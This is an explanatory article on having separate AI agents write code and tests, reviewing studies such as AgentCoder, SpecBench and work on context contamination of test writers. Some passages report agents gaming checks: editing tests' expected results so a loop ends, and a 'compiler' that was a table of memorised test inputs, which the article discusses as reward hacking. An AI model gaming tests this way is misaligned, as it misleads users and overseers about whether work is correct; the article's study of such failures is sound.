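# Having Different AI Agents Write the Tests and the Code

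## Why a coding agent's own tests are weak evidence

In role separation, one AI agent, the implementer, writes or repairs a program, and a different agent, the tester, writes the tests for it. Human software teams have divided the work in similar ways for decades. Role separation has become more urgent because a single AI agent can now take a written request, write the program and its tests, run the tests and report the job finished without anyone reading the code. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

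### The agent, its loop and its tests

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. In ordinary use, the agent reads a request, writes code, runs some tests, fixes what failed and repeats this until it stops. The harness is the conventional software around the model, which runs the tests, passes messages and enforces permissions. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, and it has to hold the request, the conversation so far, any open files and the output of earlier commands. The agent's first guess about what the request means is therefore usually still in the context window when it writes the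 tests.

The request is often a specification, a written statement of what the program must do. Suppose a shop's specification includes the line "orders over 50 ship free, others pay 5". A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for the shop might call the shipping function with an order of 80 and check that the fee is 0. That expected value is called the oracle. In his textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers required one in every test case. O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, an extract from the second edition, explains that people tend to accept a plausible wrong answer as correct when the expected result wasn't fixed in advance.

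A passing test shows that the program and the oracle agree on one input. Checking whether they are right requires something the agent didn't produce. Researchers commonly use a reference solution, a program they accept as correct, often the one that human developers wrote. The shop's reference solution would charge nothing when the total is greater than 50, and 5 otherwise. Researchers also add deliberate errors, called seeded faults or mutants, to the reference solution to see whether a set of tests detects them. For example, changing "greater than" to "at least" affects only an order of exactly 50, so tests with orders of 80 and 20 miss it.

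The program itself is usually scored by pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes all of the evaluators' tests. These are normally hidden tests, which the agent cannot read. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If c out of n attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from the n is correct is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With k = 1 this reduces to c/n, so six successes in eight attempts give 0.75. The reported score is the average over all problems.

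### How little a passing run adds

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents long chains of requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and checked about 55,000 submissions against hidden tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests only slightly less often than submissions without one, 8.3% of the time compared with about 9%. The second rate is inferred from the overall failure rate of 8.6% and the fact that 59% of failures came after a passing run.

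*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set much harder tasks, in which agents had to extend each of 73 software features over two to ten stages. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 52.7% of the stages that ended with their own tests passing, and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failure in their own tests. Easy stages might produce both passing tests and correct code, so *FeatureArc* also compared agents on the same stage, and the rates were then 52.9% and 47.9%. A passing run is therefore some evidence that the code is correct, but not enough to justify releasing it.

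Agents may still benefit from writing tests. Yu and colleagues had one agent write tests first, then the code, and then revise both for up to ten rounds. Using GPT-5-mini, it correctly completed 78.2% of 455 missing functions, compared with 61.3% for a general-purpose agent using the same model. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit on a different task, repairing reported bugs. They prompted four models to write more or fewer new test files, and the number of bugs fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant difference. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, and printing a value does not test whether it is correct. Even in Yu and colleagues' experiment, most of the programs that failed in the end had passed the agent's own tests.

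*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives three explanations for results of this kind: passing the tests becomes the goal, the code and the tests are based on the same misreading, or the code is correct but the tests don't check all of its behaviour.

### Tests that become the target

A loop that stops once the tests pass will accept any program that passes them, and far more programs pass a handful of tests than satisfy the specification. If the tests check only orders of 80 and 20, a shipping function that returns 0 for the first, 5 for the second and nonsense for every other order would end the loop. An agent that can edit the tests can end it even more easily by changing the expected results.

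*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect across 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that exercised each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often far lower. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs.

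Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails produces the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on the visible score. *Building to the Test* (2026) also warns that when an agent can call its checker during development, a passing score does not establish that the agent built what the user asked for.

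### Code and tests that share a misreading

No pressure to pass is needed for the next kind of error. Suppose the agent takes "orders over 50" to mean "orders of 50 or more". It writes the function on that reading, and then, quite sensibly, tests the boundary:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
```

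The test passes, but both the test and the code are wrong. Under the specification, an order of exactly 50 is not over 50, so it should pay 5. The test looks like careful work because it checks a boundary, where programmers often make mistakes. Rerunning it will not reveal the error, and neither will adding more tests based on the same misreading of the specification.

A second reader who is given the specification but has not seen the function may take "over" to mean "more than". Their test then expects a fee of 5 at exactly 50, and the agent's code fails it. The failure alone does not show who is right, but it prompts someone to reread the sentence. If the second reader also takes "over" to mean "50 or more", the new test expects 0, the code passes, and both tests agree on the wrong fee. The error also goes undetected if the second reader understands the word correctly but tests only 80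 and 20. Had the function been correct, a second reader who misread "over" would have produced a false alarm, a test that fails a correct program because its expected result is wrong.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a useful test in Django, a widely used web framework. An agent's first patch checked the type of an argument only when the argument was non-empty, so the check missed an empty list. A separate agent wrote a test that used an empty list. The patch failed, and the first agent corrected the condition.

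Misreadings are hard to count because a wrong result can also come from a logic error. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code and passed its own tests, which touched every stated criterion, but failed the hidden tests. They attributed 54% of these failures to wrong logic or a misread specification, without separating the two. In a sample of 60 such conflicts, the specifications stated the behaviour the agent got wrong in 34 cases and implied it in another 12. In the remaining 14, the behaviour depended on the existing code. A careful second reader with only the specifications could therefore have caught at most 46 of the 60.

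### Correct code with unchecked behaviour

An agent may also read the line correctly and write "greater than 50", but test only orders of 80 and 20. The program is correct, but if a later edit changes "greater than" to "at least", the old tests will still pass and customers with orders of exactly 50 will wrongly get free delivery.

This was the only one of the three problems that Sion and April saw in their own experiment. Their implementer built three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The implementer's own tests caught 85% of 46 seeded faults, a respectable fault detection rate (the share of faulty programs on which at least one valid test fails). The faults they missed were subtle. One service, for example, had to use a key to prevent a repeated payment request from charging a user twice. The agent correctly tied the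 key to the user but never tested this. As a result, a seeded fault that tied the key to the login session passed the agent's tests in every run.

The problems tend to appear later. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, agents often broke something that had worked before. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases, the test that failed belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents were mostly breaking features they had built themselves, and their earlier tests had not prevented it.

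A separate tester will not necessarily be more thorough. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from the specification alone. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that were 96% valid but caught only 55.5% of the seeded faults. Programs that the same model wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. In a typical miss, a command had to accept several file paths but was tested with only one, so the test could not detect a fault that made the command ignore the second. The agents were not testing their own code, so authorship cannot explain the gaps in their tests.

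### The older practice of independent testing

Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs. He compared them to writers, who make poor proofreaders of their own work (reproduced in University of Auckland lecture slides, 2015). He also thought it was psychologically difficult, because successful testing means finding fault with something they have just built.

Standards for critical software make this advice an organisational requirement. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the people checking the work form their own view of the problem, answer to different managers and have a separate budget. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) bases its requirements on the system's integrity level. DO-178C, which covers airborne software, likewise calls for more verification and independence as the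 consequences of failure become more serious. A volume from the National Academies Press describes independence as the verification team's freedom to work without interference, and warns that deadlines and tight budgets lead managers to cut such work when they should expand it.

Sion and April apply these ideas to agents. They argue that the implementer's loop should not start, configure or stop the tester, and that the tester should gain nothing from a passing result.

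### Four measures that people run together

A second human tester has a separate memory, a different education and, often, different file permissions. With software agents, the team chooses each of these differences separately, and "we use an independent test agent" may refer to any of them.

A second agent can be just a second set of instructions. AgentCoder, an early framework of this type, has a separate agent design the tests, but a team could also tell the same model, in the same conversation, to act as the tester. The model would then still have the note "free from 50" in its context when it chose the expected fee.

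Context isolation gives the tester a separate context that excludes the implementer's conversation, notes and files, so the tester has to interpret "over" afresh. It may still arrive at the same wrong answer, because it is the same model with the same training. Tao and colleagues explicitly limit their claim of independence to what the two agents read and which files they may change. They do not claim that the agents' errors are statistically independent.

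A tester that runs on a different model from the implementer has had different training, so it might interpret the requirement differently. How often two agents on the same model make the same mistake still has to be measured. The different model may also be worse at writing tests, and if the harness shows it the implementer's code and explanation, it can pick up the implementer's misreading.

Restricted access concerns what the implementer can do with the tests, whoever wrote them. The implementer can read and run read-only tests but cannot change them. It cannot read hidden tests, although the harness may report something about the results. Frozen tests stay the same while the implementer revises its work. All of these can be used with a single agent, for instance when a person supplies the tests. They make it harder to pass by altering the check, but they don't correct a bad oracle. If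 the frozen test wrongly requires free delivery at exactly 50, the correct program will fail it every time.

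## How AgentCoder and similar frameworks divide the work

AgentCoder, first published in December 2023, is the framework that later work on separate testers most often cites. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the tester its own instructions and context, but ran it on the same model as the implementer in each experiment. Any benefit therefore had to come from the instructions, the separate contexts and the loop around the agents.

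The tasks were small, each requiring one Python function based on a short description. HumanEval, the main benchmark, has 164 such problems, and MBPP has 974, mostly simple ones.

### From the task to a tested function

The implementer receives the function's name, its description and usually two or three example results. Its prompt sets out four stages: clarify the task, choose an algorithm, write pseudocode, and translate it into Python. In Huang and colleagues' example, the function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The implementer chose to compare every pair and wrote two nested loops.

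The tester gets the same description in a separate conversation and never sees the implementer's code. It is prompted to write basic tests of normal use, edge tests of unusual or extreme inputs, and large-scale tests of performance. For the threshold function, it wrote tests with ordinary lists, an empty list, a list of identical numbers and a list of 100,000 numbers.

A third component, the "test executor agent", is a plain Python script, so it is effectively part of the harness. It runs the tests against the function and returns the function to the user if they all pass. Otherwise it sends the error messages to the implementer, which writes a new version. This continues for up to five rounds. The loop rewrites only the code, and no step checks whether a failing test is wrong, so a correct program that fails a faulty test goes back for repair.

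The printed example also contains a mistake that Huang and colleagues do not mention. The task asks whether two numbers are *closer than* the threshold, so a distance equal to the threshold should not count, but the implementer's code uses "less than or equal to". The tester makes the same mistake. It expects "true" for the list 1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0 with a threshold of 1.0, although the closest two numbers are exactly 1.0 apart, and for three identical numbers with a threshold of 0, so the code passes both incorrect tests. This shared misreading resembles that of "over 50" in the shop's specification, but here the two agents had separate contexts.

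One of the large-scale tests uses 100,000 evenly spaced numbers and a threshold so small that no pair is close enough, so the nested loops make about five billion comparisons before returning "false". An executor with a time limit of a few seconds would report a failure, even though the task does not mention speed.

### Why Huang and colleagues separated the roles

AgentCoder assigns coding and testing to different agents mainly to reduce bias, because an agent's tests tend to share the gaps in the code it has just written. The paper also cites earlier findings that a model focused on producing good code may produce worse tests, and suggests that doing both jobs in one conversation divides the model's attention.

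To illustrate the bias, Huang and colleagues used CodeCoT, an earlier method in which one agent writes both the code and the tests. CodeCoT's version of the threshold function did not take the absolute value of the difference, and its tests contained only lists in ascending order. Huang and colleagues attributed the narrow tests to the code. But the lists in AgentCoder's printed tests never decrease either, so the example is poor evidence that separation widened the tests.

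AgentCoder also keeps the number of agents small to reduce token use. Earlier frameworks had five or seven agents, which used many tokens to communicate with each other. With GPT-4, AgentCoder used 56,900 tokens on HumanEval, compared with 138,200 for MetaGPT and 183,700 for ChatDev.

### What each part contributed

The detailed experiments used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. On HumanEval, the implementer alone scored 61.0% pass@1. Letting it read and reason about the tester's tests, without running the code, gave 64.0%. Running the code against only the few examples supplied with the task gave 64.6%. The full framework scored 79.9%, solving 131 problems compared with 100 for the implementer alone. On MBPP, the corresponding scores were 47.9%, 62.3%, 69.3% and 89.9%.

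Most of the improvement came early. The HumanEval score was 74.4% after one round of revision, and four more rounds added only nine solved problems.

These results support running a fairly thorough set of tests and giving the errors back to the implementer. They provide little evidence about separating the tester from the implementer, because removing the tester also removed all of its tests. The four-stage prompt did not help consistently. With it, the implementer did slightly better on HumanEval than GPT-3.5 with a plain request, which scored 57.3%, but worse on MBPP, where the plain request scored 52.2%.

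Even in the full framework, roughly one in eight of the tests for HumanEval would have rejected a correct program. Huang and colleagues counted a test as accurate if the reference solution passed it, and 87.8% of the tests were accurate. With GPT-4, accuracy rose only slightly, to 89.6%.

### One agent doing both jobs

Huang and colleagues also compared AgentCoder with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation. Both setups used GPT-3.5.

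| Measure | One agent, HumanEval | AgentCoder, HumanEval | One agent, MBPP | AgentCoder, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 71.3% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 89.9% |
| Accurate tests | 61.0% | 87.8% | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Lines of the reference solution that the tests ran | 72.5% | 87.5% | 75.9% | 89.5% |

AgentCoder solved 14 more HumanEval problems and wrote far more accurate tests. The difference in pass@1 was even larger on versions of the benchmarks with more demanding hidden tests, at 77.4% against 61.6% for HumanEval and 89.1% against 59.1% for MBPP. This is the paper's most direct evidence for separating the roles.

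However, the two setups may have differed in more than the separation of roles. The description of the single agent omits its prompt, number of revision rounds and token use. If the single agent did not receive the tester's instructions to cover basic, edge and large-scale cases, the tester's better prompt could explain much of the difference in test quality. Huang and colleagues credit their prompt when they compare AgentCoder's test accuracy with that of other methods.

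Other results in the same paper suggest that such details matter a lot. CodeCoT also used one agent on GPT-3.5, and 79.0% of its MBPP tests were accurate, compared with 51.8% for the single agent in the direct comparison. Its pass@1 on HumanEval was 79.3%, which means it solved one problem fewer than AgentCoder. It scored well below AgentCoder on the more demanding versions, at 69.5% and 63.0%, but its scores came from a separate publication, so that comparison isn't controlled either.

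The experiment shows that AgentCoder as a whole beat one particular single-agent setup. Attributing the difference to the use of separate agents for tests and code would require giving both setups the same testing instructions, the same number of rounds, and the same limit on tokens or model calls.

### The re-run on six open models

In *AdaCoder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AgentCoder's benefit carried over to other models. They ran AgentCoder's published code with its default settings on six open models that can write code, from two families, and compared the results with those from prompting each model directly, without a framework.

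| Model | Direct request, HumanEval | AgentCoder, HumanEval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 32.69% | 31.71% | −0.98 |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 36.65% | 35.98% | −0.67 |
| CodeLlama-Python 34B | 43.72% | 48.17% | +4.45 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.39% | 34.15% | −15.24 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.54% | 60.37% | +1.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.63% | 46.95% | −17.68 |

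AgentCoder lowered pass@1 by an average of 8.29% in relative terms, or about 4.7 percentage points, with relative changes ranging from −30.86% to +10.18%. Two DeepSeek models account for nearly all of the average drop. On MBPP, the average relative drop was larger, at 18.46%, and the smallest model's pass@1 fell from 47.80% to 21.60%.

On HumanEval, the framework also added an average of 10.44 times the tokens of a direct request, for a total of about eleven times as many. Inference took five to six times as long.

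Zhu and colleagues observed that AgentCoder often produced buggy code that the later steps could not fix. To find out why, they compared programs before and after failed repairs, examining 1,859 pairs across AgentCoder and three other frameworks. In 17.54% of the pairs, the model returned exactly the same code. In another 23.02% the error message did not change, and in 4.90% the model emptied the function. Nearly half of the failed repairs therefore made no progress, though each used another round of tokens. The most successful case was AgentCoder on the largest CodeLlama model, where five rounds raised the score from 41.46% to 48.17%.

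They also argue that incorrect generated tests lead the implementer to damage good code. That is plausible because the loop has no step for challenging a test, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many of the tests were wrong. Wrong generated tests also cannot explain every decline. Self-Collaboration, which by their account checks code with the examples supplied in the task, lowered the average HumanEval score by even more, 10.55%. MapCoder and INTERVENOR, two other frameworks that rely on supplied examples, raised the score for all six models.

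Superficial coding errors may also have accounted for some of AgentCoder's losses, though the re-run did not separate them from the effect of bad tests. The AdaCoder framework that Zhu and colleagues built in response includes a simple script that repairs indentation, missing imports and functions cut off at the end. Without that script, AdaCoder's score with DeepSeek-Coder 33B fell from 90.85% to 70.73%, the largest drop among the ten models they tried. The same model also lost the most points under AgentCoder.

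AdaCoder has no agent that writes tests. A script checks the first program against the supplied examples, and a planning agent helps with another attempt only if the program fails. With GPT-3.5, AdaCoder reached 96.95% on HumanEval, compared with the 79.9% that Huang and colleagues reported for AgentCoder. The two papers' scores are not a controlled comparison, but they show that a separate test writer is not the only way to get a high score on short functions that come with reliable examples.

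### Testers with other jobs

Other frameworks from the same period also had agents called testers, but these agents did different jobs. Self-Collaboration, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, has an analyst, a coder and a tester. According to Huang and colleagues, its tester predicts whether the code contains a bug, and nothing runs the program. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the published code, list Self-Collaboration among the frameworks that check programs against supplied examples. The two descriptions may refer to different versions. If the tester only reads the code, the benefit is probably limited, since adding tests that nobody ran raised the HumanEval score by only three points in AgentCoder's own experiments. Such a tester works more like a code reviewer, giving an opinion rather than tests that can be rerun after the next edit.

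MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company. Huang and colleagues count five agents in MetaGPT and seven in ChatDev, with tasks such as planning, design, programming and testing. Later agents build on the work of earlier ones, including written requirements and designs. This can help with a program too large for one prompt, but it also gives the implementer and the tester a common source of error. If an earlier agent miscopies "orders over 50" as "orders of 50 or more", both can work from the mistake and arrive at the same wrong fee. Huang and colleagues also say that MetaGPT's tests are not independent of the code. With GPT-4, 79.3% of those tests were accurate on HumanEval, compared with 89.6% of AgentCoder's, although the prompts and the rest of the framework also differed.

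CodeT has the model write several candidate programs and uses generated tests to help choose among them, without a repair loop. In the scores that Huang and colleagues collected, CodeT raised the HumanEval result of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, from 47.0% to 65.8%.

Bad tests do less harm when choosing among candidate programs than when repairing a single one. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the shop's shipping function, and one test wrongly expects a fee of 4 for a small order. All ten versions fail it, so the test does not affect the choice. In AgentCoder's loop, a correct function would keep failing that test and being sent back until the rounds ran out. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, also point out that generated tests can improve the choice of program even when some of them are incorrect. Choosing among candidates still fails if most of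 the candidates and most of the tests contain the same misreading, because the correct candidate will then disagree with most of both.

### The pattern in 2026

A separate tester is now a standard role. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024), a review of 71 studies, lists it among the common roles in code generation, along with the programmer, the reviewer, an orchestrator that assigns work and a retriever that looks up information. According to the review, the tester writes tests when nobody has supplied any.

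The evidence on these frameworks lags behind current models. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 academic and industry sources and named AgentCoder, MetaGPT and ChatDev as typical examples. Of the 52 sources that used a benchmark, 29 used HumanEval and only six used SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from existing software projects. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models. The searches ended in 2025, so the review does not cover the newest systems. Nine of the sources reported problems with computational cost, and nine reported problems with verification.

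Many newer designs keep a separate tester but let it read the code before writing tests. In *AgentForge* (2026), the tester receives the generated code and a description of the current step, and a separate debugger repairs the code. *TraceDev* (2026) follows the document-based approach. A designer produces diagrams, a developer turns them into code, and the tester receives both the written use case and that code. Calling these systems "AgentCoder-style" would obscure the difference that Huang and colleagues considered most important, which is whether the tester sees the code.

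General-purpose coding agents can also make it optional to separate testing from coding. OpenHands, an open-source framework, can give its main agent a tool for delegating work to subagents. The agent can choose during the task whether to use this tool to create a tester, whereas AgentCoder's harness separates the roles in every run.

Liang and colleagues ask what separating the agents changes in a given system. Separation might give the agents different information, let one of them reject work, produce a wider range of attempts, or simply allow more computation.

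A recent design by Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) changes several of these at once. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* cites AgentCoder as a precedent and applies the idea to 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure bends under load. The researchers adopted it after studying 249 incorrect programs from agents that had checked their own work. In 28.5% of them, the code and its checks shared an error or an unverified assumption.

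Their implementer and tester keep separate conversation histories, and both receive the specification. The implementer may run its code up to three times before it must submit a version. The tester receives that version in compiled form, so it can run the program but not read its source code. It writes tests from the specification, and the harness reruns them on every new version. The implementer receives written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the test files. Only the tester can approve the final program.

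Unlike AgentCoder's tester, this one stays active throughout and can rewrite or remove its own tests. In one run, the implementer's first program matched a known solution almost exactly, but the tester found failures under other loads and mesh shapes. The first correction reduced the failures from seven to four out of 15 tests. The tester then found that moving the whole boundary by the same amount shifted an interior point incorrectly, which led the implementer to find a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests and the separate evaluation.

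To measure consistency, Hamdi and colleagues estimated the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed, as well as the usual chance that at least one does. If c out of n attempts are correct, the chance that all three succeed is estimated as C(c, 3)/C(n, 3). For a task with three successes in five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 100%, but the chance of three is only 10%. With GPT-6 Astra as the implementer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, the averages over all tasks were 97.6% for at least one success and 88.8% for three, and six of 85 final programs were wrong. With the roles reversed, the averages were 91.8% and 84.7%, and ten of 85 programs were wrong.

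These were the two highest consistency scores in the study, but they don't isolate the effect of separate roles. The implementer and the tester always ran on different models, and the study didn't test either model working alone with the ability to run and revise its code. The only single-agent scores for the two models come from one-shot attempts, in which the chance of three successes was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. The pair scored 20.0 points higher than one-shot Astra when Astra was the implementer, and 5.3 points higher than one-shot Fable when Fable was. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.2 points on the same measure from being able to run and revise its own code, without a tester.

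## What the tester may see of the implementer's work

It is easy to keep the implementer's code from the tester, as AgentCoder does, when the task is one short function. In a larger project, both agents usually work in the same repository, and the tester can pick up the implementer's interpretation of the specification from a shared conversation, a plan or notes file, the source code, commit messages, or a coordinating agent's summary. If the implementer has misread "orders over 50" as including orders of exactly 50, the tester might find "free from 50" in the notes or `total >= 50` in the code.

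### Why earlier text affects the tests

A language model writes a test one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. If s is the specification, c is the implementer's code and t₁, …, tₙ are the tokens of the test, the probability of the whole test is

P(t₁, …, tₙ | s, c) = ∏ P(tᵢ | s, c, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Removing the implementer's code from the tester's context can change the probability of every token the tester writes. If the context includes `total >= 50`, the tester is more likely to write 0 as the expected fee for an order of 50, even though the specification is there too.

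Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this kind of influence on reasoning problems. They gave 11 models one or two incorrect draft solutions, told them to check each draft, and compared the results with the models' answers when given no drafts. Accuracy usually fell by about 10 to 20%. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, the new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong draft. The effect persisted when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, so telling a tester to distrust the code is unlikely to be enough. Stronger models lost less accuracy. On 13 problems from a mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 94.2% to 90.4% and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 18.8%.

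A model may also be more lenient towards its own work when it reviews that work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how correct code patches were. They measured the chance that a working patch would get a higher rating than a failing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new context, 0.92 when the model had written it in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response.

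Giving the tester a new context may help little if it can still see the implementer's work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had a model look for them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not a statistically significant difference. Only a second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

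### Tests written with and without the faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect on tests directly. It used three Python benchmarks: MBPP, HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries). Five models wrote ten programs for each task, with randomness set fairly high so that the programs varied.

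The researchers kept programs that ran without crashing, gave at least one wrong output, and passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. Their difficulty score was 1 − |F|/|T|, where |T| is the number of tests and |F| is the number the program fails, so a program that fails 3 of 40 tests scores 0.925. The remaining programs were mostly correct, with faults that are hard to find.

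The models then wrote tests for these programs. A simple loop repaired tests that did not compile, but did not change their expected results. Tests written in a new context from only the task description had a fault detection rate of 25%, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty program in the same conversation. To keep the programs identical across conditions, the researchers inserted each one into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer.

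The study also tested showing the model the description and the code together in a new context, as well as three prompting techniques meant to improve tests. In one technique, the model summarised the code before writing tests. In chain of thought, it reasoned about the expected behaviour first, and in chain of verification, it questioned and corrected its tests afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each condition lost compared with showing the description alone.

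| Model | Description and code, new context | Summary first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
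| Average of the five | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

All of these losses were statistically significant. The averages come from the five rows. The paper's stated averages, 13.4 for chain of thought and 11.7 for the shared conversation, do not match its figures for each model.

Showing the models the code in a new context hurt the tests about as much as staying in the same conversation. Once the models had the code, they made little use of the description. Tests written from the code alone lost 15.1 points, and adding the description recovered only 1.9 of those points, which was not a significant gain for any model.

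With chain of verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. The tests written from the description did not run noticeably more of the code, and they were often less likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently. The probable explanation is that models with access to the code reached the fault but recorded the wrong output as the expected one. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not separately measure whether the expected results were correct.

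Hiding the code from the tester helped even when the descriptions were poor. On MBPP, the researchers replaced each description with three deliberately weakened versions. Tests written from the weakened versions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code.

Every program in the study was faulty, so the results show the loss when the implementer has made a mistake, not the average loss in a project where most of the code is correct. The tasks were also small, and none of the five models was among the strongest available. Even when the tester had not seen the code, the tests missed three quarters of the faults.

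### Writing tests first is a separate choice

The order of work affects a tester's independence only by changing what the tester can read. Konstantinou and colleagues call their description-only condition a "test-driven workflow", but a model that receives only the description would write the same tests whether or not the code already existed.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial of writing tests first within one agent's conversation. In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a failing test, adds just enough code to pass it, tidies the design and repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three programming tasks with and without instructions to work this way. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how the agent had produced them.

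Each of the five batches contained two TDD and two non-TDD solutions, although the three batches for the medium-sized task reused the same non-TDD pair. A non-TDD solution came first in four batches. Mutation scores, the share of small seeded faults that the tests caught, were 77% to 94% with TDD and 84% to 92% without it. TDD used roughly 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, though this overstates the difference in cost because many were cheap re-reads of earlier text.

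Tests written before the code can still share the implementer's mistakes. Some TDD sessions produced tests that ran the program's own code to calculate the expected answer. In one TDD solution, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and a test required that result. The agent had the whole request in its context before writing its first test, so it could misread the request before writing either the test or the code. The trial was far too small to show that TDD is useless to agents, and another model judged the quality.

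Haldeman's *Teaching the Agent Our Craft* (2026) describes a workflow at the consultancy 8th Light. The main agent plans a feature as a series of short cycles, and a developer approves the plan. In each cycle, a separate test-writing agent starts with a new context, receives only a short description of the required behaviour, writes tests and confirms that they fail. The main agent then writes the code.

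A script prevents the tester's editing tools from changing anything except test files, but the tester can still read the source code, including code from earlier cycles. The new code stays out of its context only because the main agent hasn't written it yet.

| Arrangement | Tests written first | New context | Code out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDD runs in *TDD inside the agent loop* | Yes | No | Only code not yet written |
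| Haldeman's workflow | Yes | Yes | Only code not yet written |
| Konstantinou and colleagues, description and code | No | Yes | No |
| Konstantinou and colleagues, description only | Makes no difference | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping the implementer's reading out

Starting the tester in a new conversation keeps it from seeing the implementer's reasoning, and many agent tools can do this by launching a subagent. The tester also won't see anything the user explained in the chat, so if the user clarified what "over 50" means, someone has to add that to the specification. The tester will use more tokens to read files that the implementer has already read.

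A shared plan is harder to remove because it may contain details that both agents need, such as the function's name. In Haldeman's workflow, the main agent writes the description that the tester receives. If the description includes "an order of 50 ships free", the tester will test for that, even with a clean context. The developer who approves the plan may catch a mistake in it, but it is safer for the harness to copy the requirement word for word from the approved specification. Names and parameters can go in a separate interface file. The tester then has to work out the test cases itself, and someone has to keep the interface file up to date.

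The tester's access to source files should be blocked, because it can easily ignore an instruction not to open them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) gives the tester a copy of the repository in which placeholders replace the code for the behaviour under test and fail with an "implementation hidden" error. The tester can read the remaining code and run whatever still loads, but it cannot run its tests against the real implementation, so simple mistakes, such as a wrong import, may go unnoticed until the final run. A harness can catch some of these mistakes earlier by returning compilation errors while withholding the program's outputs.

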